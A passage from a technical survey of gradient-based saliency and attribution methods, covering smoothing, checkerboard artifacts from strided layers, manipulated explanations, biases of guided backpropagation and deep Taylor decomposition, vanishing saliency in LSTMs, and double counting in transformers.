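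The parameter β controls how sharply the slope changes. With β = 1, the slope rises from 0.27 at z = −1 to 0.73 at z = 1. With β = 10, it rises from almost 0 to almost 1 between the same points, and as β goes to infinity the function becomes a ReLU.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained small convolutional networks that, for each dataset, were identical except for β. The networks had three layers for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), four for CIFAR-10, and five for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet used at two resolutions. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random initializations. In all four settings, expected frequency rose on average as β increased, although individual runs varied considerably. The shape of the spectrum depended on the data. Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette produced spikes at middle frequencies, and some networks had extra power at the very highest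 frequencies. The researchers suspect that this reflects a reliance on object edges, which are less distinct in CIFAR-10.

For a fair comparison, each network was trained only until its validation accuracy reached a cap of 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 60% on Imagenette. When Imagenette networks were trained without the cap for about 200 epochs, smoothing lowered their final accuracy, and the link between β and graininess was less clear. The clearest evidence for this link therefore comes from networks that are much less accurate than people would want in practice.

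Their tests of other design choices are hard to reconcile with the theory of shattering. In trained networks, depth made little difference to the spectrum. Skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies, and batch normalization increased them a lot. Mehrpanah and colleagues note the tension with Balduzzi and colleagues, who found that skip connections reduce gradient noise. Both findings can be true, because Balduzzi's concerns how similar gradients are at different inputs, while Mehrpanah's concerns how grainy a single map is. For example, a network's maps could all be equally grainy, with the grains in the same places for every image.

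Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made gradient maps visibly cleaner for Inception and for a network trained on handwritten digits, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on the spectrum.

Many recent networks replace ReLU with smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU, which is zΦ(z). Myana and colleagues describe these as the norm in modern architectures, but smooth activations alone do not seem to solve the problem of noisy gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two versions of a vision transformer on Imagenette, and the GELU version had a slightly higher expected frequency (0.248) than the ReLU version (0.239), the reverse of what their theory predicts. They conclude that the transformer architecture matters more here than the activation function. In Myana and colleagues' experiments, the gains from Entropy-Regularized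 IG were as large on ReLU networks as on smooth ones.

### The explanation gap

Instead of training a smoother network, most methods smooth the explanation of an existing one. SmoothGrad's average over noisy images, for example, is the exact gradient of a different function, a blurred version of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a function a surrogate. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, added up over the data. For most methods nobody can write the surrogate down, so they use the change in expected frequency as a substitute:

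ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) − EF(explanation)|

The table gives their results for the Imagenette networks, multiplied by 10⁴. The first number in each cell is the expected frequency and the second is the gap.

| Method | ReLU network | Softplus network (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390, gap 0 | 0.202, gap 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, gap 0.104 | 0.196, gap 0.005 |
| IG | 0.396, gap 0.007 | 0.205, gap 0.003 |
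| Grad-CAM | 0.293, gap 0.097 | 0.177, gap 0.025 |

SmoothGrad makes the ReLU network's map about a quarter less grainy but introduces a large gap. The softplus network's plain gradient is already smoother than the smoothed ReLU map, so SmoothGrad changes it little. The pattern was weaker in networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 in a ResNet-50 and 0.001 in a vision transformer. Grad-CAM had the largest gap in both, at 0.130 and 0.041.

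The gap is a useful warning that smoothing changes what is being explained. It is a poor measure of faithfulness in the usual sense, because it treats the plain gradient as perfect by definition. For f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the plain gradient has a gap of zero. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.005 gives a slope of 1.00 everywhere and has an average squared gap of 50, although 1 is a far better estimate of how much x matters. The frequency-based substitute also fails when a heatmap shifts sideways, off the object and onto the background, because the shift leaves the expected frequency unchanged and the measured gap would be zero.

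### Curvature and manipulated explanations

If gradients change quickly from one image to the next, someone can exploit this to choose what an explanation shows. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Its heatmap then resembled the heatmap for a cat, although the network's output stayed almost the same.

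They did this by searching for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ balances the two goals. The search needs the derivative of the explanation, which for a gradient map is a second derivative of the network. In a ReLU network that is zero almost everywhere, so Dombrowski and colleagues searched with softplus in place of the ReLUs and then checked the altered image on the original network.

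The attack worked on all six explanation methods tested, including gradient×input, IG and LRP, with 100 images per method on VGG-16. No image changed class, and the typical change in the output was around 0.001. Results were similar for the gradient method on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Completeness does not protect IG from the attack, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions.

They explain this geometrically. All the images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a step along it leaves the output unchanged but changes the gradient's direction, and therefore the explanation. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

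The function max(x₁, x₂), on which gradient×input is already known to be unstable, has such a kink. It equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so softplus can smooth it:

| β | Gradient at (3.01, 3) | Gradient at (3, 3.01) | Output at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (ReLU) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3.01 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 3.013 |
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 3.07 |
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 3.70 |

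With the ReLU, moving each input by 0.01 transfers all of the gradient from x₁ to x₂. With β = 10, the same step transfers 0.05 of it, and with β = 1, only 0.005. More generally, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that in softplus networks whose gradient does not come too close to zero, the gradient's direction changes by at most β · C · d, where d is the distance travelled along the surface and C depends on the weights. If the surface is folded, d can be much longer than the straight line between two images, which is another reason images that look alike can get different explanations.

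The last column of the table shows that smoothing changes the function's output. With β = 1, the smoothed function returns 3.70 where the original returns 3.01, so its stable gradient is the gradient of a noticeably different function.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose using the smoothed network only to compute the explanation, which they call β-smoothing. A β of around 1 worked well. For manipulated images, the method restored much of the original heatmap. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy. For a network with a single layer, they proved that β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and nearly Gaussian noise. In deeper networks, the two methods only produce similar-looking heatmaps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but both methods resisted such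 attacks much better than the plain gradient.

*Playing the network backward* mentions later work that trains softplus networks from scratch as a defence, so that the network being explained is the same one that makes the predictions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) keeps the ReLUs in the forward pass and softens them only in the backward pass, where each neuron multiplies the signal by Φ(z/τ). With τ = 1, a neuron at z = −0.1 passes on 46% of the signal and one at z = 0.1 passes on 54%, where a ReLU would pass on 0% and 100%. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the backward signal is no longer the network's gradient.

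### Stride and pooling

Image classifiers shrink their feature maps several times between the input and the logit, and the method they use can leave a regular grid pattern in the gradient. One common method is a convolution with stride 2, which moves its kernel, a small grid of weights, two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with a kernel whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

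Since the kernel is two pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, each pixel meets only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output with respect to a pixel is simply that weight. On a 4 × 4 image, the rows of the gradient are

(1, 1, 1, 1)
(1, −1, 1, −1)
(1, 1, 1, 1)
(1, −1, 1, −1)

whatever the image shows. With stride 1, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights and have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

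Larger kernels overlap, but often unevenly. With a 3 × 3 kernel and stride 2, some pixels are multiplied by one weight, some by two and some by four. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 kernel with stride 2, which ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through such a layer. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) notes that training uses the same uneven gradients, so they also influence the learned weights.

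Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each block. If a block contains 0.50, 0.49, 0.20 and 0.10, the whole gradient goes to the first cell. Raising the second cell to 0.51 moves the whole gradient to that cell. Average-pooling would give each cell a quarter of the gradient in both cases.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much high-frequency power each layer adds to the gradient on its way back to the input. In a ResNet-50, the power jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly level in between. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same jumps, which indicates that they come from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing the downsampling steps with average-pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies.

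Muzellec and colleagues replaced both the strided convolutions and max-pooling in the ResNet, so that comparison cannot separate their effects. VGG-16 is a better test because its convolutions all have stride 1. Max-pooling added high frequencies there too, while average-pooling removed them. Max-pooling with stride 1 added less high-frequency content than with the usual stride of 2, and increasing the stride to 4 made no further difference. So both the stride and keeping only the largest value seem to contribute.

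Grad-CAM avoids the checkerboard by stopping at a late layer, but downsampling makes its maps coarse. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces the square blocks in Grad-CAM maps of several vision transformers to the models' final feature maps, which have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of the image. A highlighted region that coarse can easily overlap a large central object, so good localization scores may overstate how precise these maps are.

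### Removing the checkerboard

Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove the checkerboard from maps computed at hidden layers, where it is especially strong:

- **Surrogate:** they replaced each strided convolution, except the first in the network, with two stride-1 convolutions and a smooth resizing step between them, and trained these to reproduce the original layer's output.
- **Backward averaging:** they left the network alone and averaged the gradient at each strided convolution over four copies, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction.
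- **Forward averaging:** they ran each strided convolution on four shifted inputs and averaged the results.

They measured noise by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The insertion and deletion results below are for DeepLIFT on ImageNet classifiers, relative to the original network. A lower deletion score is better.

| | Total variation of the gradient | Insertion score | Deletion score |
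|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | −12.6% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Backward averaging | −19.5% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Forward averaging | −21.8% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

All three made the maps smoother but worsened the deletion score. Forward averaging also cut the accuracy of ResNet-34 from 73% to 53%. The surrogate lost at most 0.2 percentage points, so the drop in accuracy cannot explain its worse deletion score. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network actually relies on some pixels more than others because of its stride, while the surrogate uses them more evenly.

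Their own kernel supports this reading. Raising the bottom-right pixel of a block by 1 lowers the summed output by 1, as the checkerboard gradient predicts. Backward averaging replaces that gradient with ½ at every pixel, which looks much cleaner but wrongly predicts a rise of ½.

### Filtering out high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues took a more general approach with FORGrad, which removes all patterns in the gradient finer than some cut-off. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that maximized the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 images. For gradient×input on ResNet-50, the best cut-off was only 10 cycles per image. The table gives the scores on a different set of images, before and after filtering.

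| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient×input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| IG | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

The gains on ResNet-50 are large and bring SmoothGrad close to the 0.41 scored by RISE, a much slower method that hides random parts of the image and records the effect. The vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, gained less with all four methods, and only its SmoothGrad score rose by more than 0.02. Filtering made IG worse on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Muzellec and colleagues expect filtering to do no harm, since removing nothing is always an option in the search for a cut-off, but a cut-off that suits one set of images may not suit another.

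They tuned the filter to this score, so the improvement might only show that the score favours smooth maps. To check this, they scored meaningless maps. A blurred spot in a random place scored −0.02, and the same pixels scattered over the image scored 0.04, so smoothness alone did not raise the score.

Filtering helped less on other checks. It barely changed the scores on a second faithfulness metric, which compares the attributions of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. Muzellec and colleagues blame a bias in that metric, which gave the scattered pixels 0.31 and the blurred spot 0.14. When they replaced removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, filtering still improved the plain gradient's score from 0.17 to 0.28, but raised IG's only from 0.06 to 0.07.

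### Noise or real behaviour

The case for smoothing depends on the speckle being meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels may instead be central to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, replaced the top-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. The patch carries no information about the class, and the network's accuracy barely changed, but its gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch. They conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, but add that some of the noise may come from sources other than irrelevant features.

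The experiment shows only that the map is a misleading guide to which pixels carry information about the class. The map still correctly describes the network's sensitivity, because a nonzero gradient on the patch means that the logit responds to those pixels, even though ideally it wouldn't.

A further experiment tested more directly what the network uses. For 100 images, the researchers switched off the network's activations either on the object or in the background. Switching off the object's activations hurt the prediction much more, yet the network's filters seemed to pass both kinds forward at similar rates. The researchers suggest that small gradients in the background grow as they pass back through the layers.

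Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, passes a signal back through a neuron only if the neuron's activation times its gradient is above a threshold. It produces very clean maps. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) argues that the method's last step, multiplying by the pixel values, erases dark objects, and that noisy maps may be accurate. If a network relies on only a few pixels, the scores for the others may well look like noise. The paper recommends smoothing the finished map openly instead of building smoothing into the method.

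Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the high frequencies in gradients are informative by using gradients to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Gradients with the high frequencies filtered out predicted nearly as well as full ones, and better than shuffled or random ones, so the researchers regard the high frequencies as uninformative. This result depends on which image changes they tried. A filtered gradient predicts the effect of any broad, smooth change exactly as well as the full gradient, because the missing high frequencies don't affect that prediction, but it would do badly on a change that raises the value of every other pixel.

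Much of the disagreement comes down to the size of the change in question. In the case of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), starting from x = 1:

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted by the slope at x = 1 | Predicted by the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00062 | 0.00066 | 0.00010 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The wiggle is real network behaviour, and anyone studying tiny changes to the input needs it. Adversarial attacks, for example, exploit it to change an image's class with imperceptible alterations. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) cites work reporting that training a network to resist these attacks also makes its gradient maps sparser and less noisy. For questions about contribution, such as how much the boat in a photograph raised the logit for "boat", the relevant change is removing the whole boat. The wiggle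 can obscure the effect of that larger change, so averaging it out can make the explanation more faithful.

Smoothing can also go too far. SmoothGrad usually adds visible noise, at 10–20% of the pixel range, so its maps describe how the network behaves on images that look different from the original. Filtering at 10 cycles per image removes both the checkerboard and any fine texture that the network relies on. A smoothed map is easier to interpret when its noise level or cut-off appears beside it, and when someone has tested its predictions using image changes of the size being studied.

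## How shared features and recurrent cells bias explanations

Some attribution methods avoid noisy gradients by replacing the gradient with a custom rule for the backward pass. Their maps look cleaner but can have a systematic bias, such as highlighting the same pixels for every class. In *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*, Rieger, Chormai and colleagues (2018) found that high accuracy does not guarantee good explanations, and that changing a network's structure can reduce the bias with little loss of accuracy.

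One hypothesis is that all classes share a dominant set of features, and that the network tells classes apart by small differences in those features. This works well for prediction, but an explanation rule that departs from the true gradient may highlight the shared features and lose the differences.

### Guided backpropagation and deep Taylor decomposition

Rieger and colleagues compared the squared gradient with two rules for ReLU networks. **Guided backpropagation** sends a signal g backwards much as the gradient does, but sets it to zero wherever it is negative:

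gⱼ = 1[zⱼ > 0] · max(0, Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ)

Here zⱼ is the sum that neuron j receives, and the first factor is 1 if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. **Deep Taylor decomposition** divides up the value of the logit, as LRP does, but only along positive weights w⁺:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ] · Rₖ

A small example shows how both rules can favour shared features. Suppose a clothing classifier has three features, each with an activation of 1: a garment's outline, the gap between its legs, and a flared hem. Two hidden neurons combine them:

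h₁ = 3·outline + gap
h₂ = 3·outline + flare

The logits are 3h₁ − 2h₂ for trousers and 3h₂ − 2h₁ for a dress, so both equal 4.

| | Outline | Gap | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, trousers | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient, dress | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation, trousers | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation, dress | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Deep Taylor, trousers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep Taylor, dress | 3 | 0 | 1 |

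In the true gradient, most of the outline's effect cancels between the two neurons, making the outline and the gap equally important for trousers. The other two rules drop the negative connection, so nothing cancels and the outline scores three times as high as the gap.

### Giving each class its own features

To reduce the bias, Rieger and colleagues changed the dense layers, the fully connected layers between the convolutions and the logits. They reserved each neuron in these layers for one class and compared four versions of the network:

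- **Unrestricted:** an ordinary network.
- **Block-sparse:** no connections between neurons reserved for different classes.
- **L1:** a penalty on the size of every weight between such neurons.
- **L1+:** the same penalty on positive weights only, since deep Taylor decomposition ignores negative ones.

They trained the unrestricted network first and then fine-tuned it into the other three. To measure how well the explanations separated classes, they compared the map R_A for an image's true class with the map R_B for the class with the next-highest output:

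1 − (R_A · R_B) / (‖R_A‖ ‖R_B‖)

This cosine distance is 0 when the two maps have the same pattern. In the clothing example it is 0.1 for both modified rules and 1.14 for the signed gradient. Rieger and colleagues squared the gradient and guided-backpropagation scores, which removes the signs and would lower their distances to 0.14 and 0.01 respectively.

| Accuracy | Unrestricted | Block-sparse | L1 | L1+ |
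|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.16% | 99.29% | 99.20% | 99.25% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.98% | 91.84% | 92.21% | 92.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.02% | 71.75% | 84.20% | 84.07% |

The L1 penalty consistently increased the distance for guided backpropagation and deep Taylor decomposition without lowering accuracy. For a pair of trousers with a flared outline, the unrestricted network gave almost the same map for "trousers" and "dress". After fine-tuning with a penalty, the trousers map highlighted the gap between the legs, while the dress map highlighted the outline.

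Plain gradients did not benefit significantly. Rieger and colleagues suggest this is because the gradient depends more on how the output varies locally than on how the network arranges its computation. In the clothing example, the gradient already subtracts what the two neurons share.

The cosine distance measures how much two maps differ, not whether either is correct, so two random maps would also score well. The penalty doesn't force the network to use separate features either, because h₁ and h₂ could both keep responding to the outline, and softmax would cancel the outline's equal contribution to the two logits.

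Later work attributes the problem more to the backpropagation rules than to what the network has learned. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever logit it starts from. Because this network is untrained, the result cannot come from learned features that classes share.

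In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a similar problem with the positive-only rule of deep Taylor decomposition. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices usually pushes every starting vector towards the same direction. Suppose each layer keeps ¾ of a neuron's relevance in place and moves ¼ to its neighbour. The starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) after one layer, and after ten layers both are within 0.0005 of (0.5, 0.5).

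Sixt and colleagues applied the positive-only rule to random relevance vectors in a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, like the one Rieger and colleagues used. At the input, the vectors' median cosine similarity was above 0.999999. The proof excludes matrices with orthogonal columns, which may help explain why separating the classes works, because if no relevance crosses between two blocks, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay orthogonal.

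### Three pictures in a row

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Rieger and colleagues suspected that this state also forms a large shared component, and that explanations would favour it over the evidence for each class.

They joined three MNIST or FashionMNIST images side by side, two from one class and one from another, and trained networks to name the majority class. Each network read the row from left to right in 12 vertical strips. They compared five recurrent cells, the units that combine the previous state with the new strip:

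| Cell | How it works | Parameters | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Combines strip and state linearly | 184,330 | 98.12% | 90.00% |
| Deep | Processes the strip before combining | 153,578 | 98.16% | 89.81% |
| ConvDeep | Processes the strip with convolutions | 151,802 | 99.22% | 92.87% |
| R-LSTM | Uses gates to control memory | 150,570 | 98.50% | 91.35% |
| ConvR-LSTM | Uses convolutions and gates | 152,125 | 99.26% | 93.33% |

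Each explanation's score is the cosine similarity between the total relevance on each image and the correct pattern, such as (1, 0, 1) when the first and third images match. The structured cells generally scored higher than the shallow cell, and the two gated cells improved clearly with all three explanation methods. With the shallow cell, deep Taylor decomposition put most of the relevance on the rightmost pixels, which the network reads last.

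A map that spreads relevance equally over all three images has a similarity score of 0.82, while one that puts it all on the last image averages 0.47 if the odd image is equally likely to be in each position. Part of the improvement could therefore come from spreading relevance more evenly, without finding the matching pair. Rieger and colleagues treated the gates as constants in deep Taylor decomposition and blocked guided backpropagation through them, so using gated cells changed the explanation procedure as well as the network.

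The shallow network's 98% accuracy on MNIST shows that it retained information from the first image. A classifier with only the last two images could determine the majority class only when they matched, which happens a third of the time. It would have to guess otherwise, so its accuracy could not exceed about 67%. The bias towards the end of the sequence therefore came from the explanation.

### How forget gates shrink the gradient

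Gradients have their own bias towards recent inputs. The LSTM, a widely used gated cell, stores information in a cell state c:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

At step t, the forget gate fₜ decides how much of the old state to keep, and the input gate iₜ decides how much of the new content c̃ₜ to add. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Along the direct path through the cell state, the chain rule gives

∂c_T/∂cₜ = f_T · f_T₋₁ · … · fₜ₊₁

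If every gate is 0.9, about 0.5% of the gradient is left after 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). With gates of 0.99, about 61% is left. Other paths run through the recurrent weights, and their contributions also shrink toward zero if those weights are small enough.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) named this effect vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their approximation overstates the decay because it includes an output-gate factor at every step, although on the direct path that factor applies only once, at the end.

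A small gradient can mean that the network has forgotten an input or that the gradient has missed it. Consider two memory cells that receive an input x = 1 and are read 50 steps later:

| | Gradient | Change when x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores x, forget gate 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Stores tanh(10x), forget gate 1 | 0.00000008 | 1 |

The first cell retains almost nothing of x, and the gradient correctly reflects this. The second cell retains x perfectly, but its tanh is saturated at x = 1, so the gradient is almost zero. Integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of 0 would give x its full contribution of 1 in the second cell.

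### Forgotten or missed?

Ismail and colleagues proposed input-cell attention to shorten the gradient's path. At each step, the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far instead of only the current one. The last step therefore connects directly to every input, and the gradient can bypass the forget gates.

They tested it on sequences of noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. In each sequence, they marked the class by adding 1 to a block of features or subtracting 1 from it. The block lay in the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. The table shows how well the gradient map overlapped with the input values, followed by the network's accuracy. The overlap measure includes the noise, so even a perfect map would score well below 1.

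| | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000, 53.4% | 0.000, 98.6% | 0.019, 100% |
| LSTM with self-attention over hidden states | 0.048, 100% | 0.048, 100% | 0.045, 100% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103, 100% | 0.124, 100% | 0.110, 100% |

The LSTM's zero scores have different causes. With the early block, its accuracy was near chance, so it had not learned to use the block, and a map that ignored the block was not wrong. Shrinking gradients may also have caused this failure to learn, because training relies on gradients. With the middle block, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so the map missed evidence that the network used.

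A test on brain scans supports the second case. Each sequence had 38 time steps from people gambling or doing a memory task, followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained only on the rest periods performed at chance, yet over 70% of the top tenth of features in the LSTM's map came from the rest period. Removing these features lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features that the input-cell attention model ranked highest lowered it by 6%, so the LSTM's own map had missed inputs that mattered more.

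Removal tests like this one are more informative than comparing the two networks' maps. Input-cell attention changes both what information the network can retain and how gradients reach the input, so a better map from the network with attention does not show which inputs the original used.

Removing a single input can still mislead when a series repeats information, as with the car detector's two wheels. Testing longer stretches of the series helps, as does testing on data where only the early inputs determine the answer.

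### Beyond recurrent cells

Vanishing gradients explain only part of the difficulty with time series. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets with known informative features and used them to compare LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention, temporal convolutional networks and transformers. They reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy, which largely excludes networks that had lost the signal altogether.

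Architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of explanation method did. For LSTMs, removing the highest-ranked features hurt accuracy about as much as removing features in a random order. This was true even for methods that don't use gradients, such as deleting features one at a time, so the effect of forget gates on gradients cannot be the only cause. The informative features were often redundant, which would also make each one look unimportant when deleted alone.

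Across architectures, the methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted almost every feature within them. Ismail and colleagues therefore scored time steps and features separately, by masking each and measuring how much the map changed, and multiplied the two scores. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve for gradient maps of a temporal convolutional network from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, but required many more gradient computations.

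Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, question how researchers score such maps. They point out that a network need not use the features that researchers planted, so a map can match those features well without being faithful. They also object to removing all the top-ranked points at once. If one point raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, although both matter. Their metric removes points one at a time and adds up the absolute changes, which gives 2 in this example.

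They tested this on a recurrent network that predicts deaths in hospital. IG scored 0.342, compared with 0.204 for Extrmask and 0.013 for ContraLSP, two newer methods designed for time series. Their own method, which applies IG while leaving random segments of the series unchanged, scored 0.366 but does not satisfy completeness. These results improve IG's standing against the newer methods, but they do not show whether it finds early inputs as reliably as late ones.

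*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Suppose x₂ = x₁ in all real data, and compare two models:

f = x₂ and f = x₂ + (x₂ − x₁)

The two models' outputs are identical on real data, but the gradient for x₁ is 0 in the first and −1 in the second. The paper counts any nonzero score for x₁ as an error, because x₁ adds nothing once x₂ is known. By the same reasoning, x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known, so both inputs would have to score zero. The example still shows that gradients can depend on a model's outputs for sequences that never occur.

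Some models have no bias towards recent inputs. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) compared ten explanation methods on convolutional and transformer recommenders. It found that gradient-based methods were reliable and that the time patterns in faithful maps reflected the task rather than simply how recent each input was. But the benchmark included no recurrent networks.

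Recurrence has returned in state space models such as Mamba, which compress a text into a fixed-size hidden state. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) found that the influence of earlier tokens fades exponentially faster in Mamba than in Pythia, a family of transformers. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites memorization tests that support this finding, which suggests that much of the fading is real forgetting. It then uses auto-encoders, networks trained to reconstruct their input, to study which information the hidden state loses. This can reveal forgetting without a gradient map, although information that remains in the hidden state may not affect the prediction.

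## How products and normalization distort gradients in transformers

Transformers connect distant positions directly, without a chain of forget gates, so their gradients do not fade with distance as an LSTM's do. But transformers also multiply activations by other activations and divide them by their standard deviation, and both operations change the total attribution that gradient×input assigns. As a result, gradient×input counts some paths through the network several times and gives others almost no weight.

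### Attention, normalization and gates

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and small dense networks called MLPs process each token separately. Each block has a skip connection around it.

**Attention** gives each token a weighted sum of vectors called values, one from every token. Each weight depends on how well the receiving token's query matches the sending token's key:

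output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The queries Q, keys K and values V are all linear functions of the tokens, so the same tokens affect both the attention weights and the values.

**Layer normalization** (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean μ of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LN(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

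**Gated activations** multiply a signal by a gate. SiLU multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and GELU works similarly. SwiGLU multiplies the outputs of two parallel branches.

### Scaling determines the total

Suppose that multiplying every input by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, so that f(cx) = cᵏf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

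Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient×input attributions. They therefore add up to the output only if k = 1.

| Function | k | Sum of gradient×input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without biases | 1 | The output |
| Product of two such networks | 2 | Twice the output |
| LayerNorm with ε = 0 | 0 | Zero |

LayerNorm has k = 0 because doubling its input doubles both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the result unchanged.

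Biases complicate the first row, but FullGrad, an extension of gradient×input, handles them by treating each bias as an extra input with its own attribution. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, call a function FullGrad-complete if the attributions of its inputs and biases sum to its output. They prove that this holds for classical convolutional networks with ReLUs, average-pooling, batch normalization and skip connections. Completeness fails for products, where the attributions sum to twice the output, and for quotients, where they sum to zero.

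### Double counting

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate the problem with a query and a key computed from the same number. Let X = 3, with a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero removes all 180. By the product rule, the gradient is

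4 · 15 + 12 · 5 = 120

and gradient×input gives 3 × 120 = 360. The first term credits X with the whole product for its effect on the query, and the second credits it with the whole product again for its effect on the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180.

Networks mix routes with different numbers of products, so gradient×input can inflate some attributions more than others and change the ranking of the inputs. For S = 6x₁ + 4x₂² at (1, 1), deleting x₁ lowers the output by 6 and deleting x₂ lowers it by 4, but gradient×input assigns them 6 and 8, which reverses their order. The error compounds when products are nested. Squaring a square gives a fourth power, which gradient×input overstates by a factor of 4, and n nested products can inflate an attribution by a factor of 2ⁿ.

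Halving is only an approximation when different inputs feed the two sides of the product. If X fed only the query and the key of 15 came from elsewhere, deleting X would still remove 180. Plain gradient×input would correctly give 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, while halving would give 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse for components that contribute more to one side than to the other.

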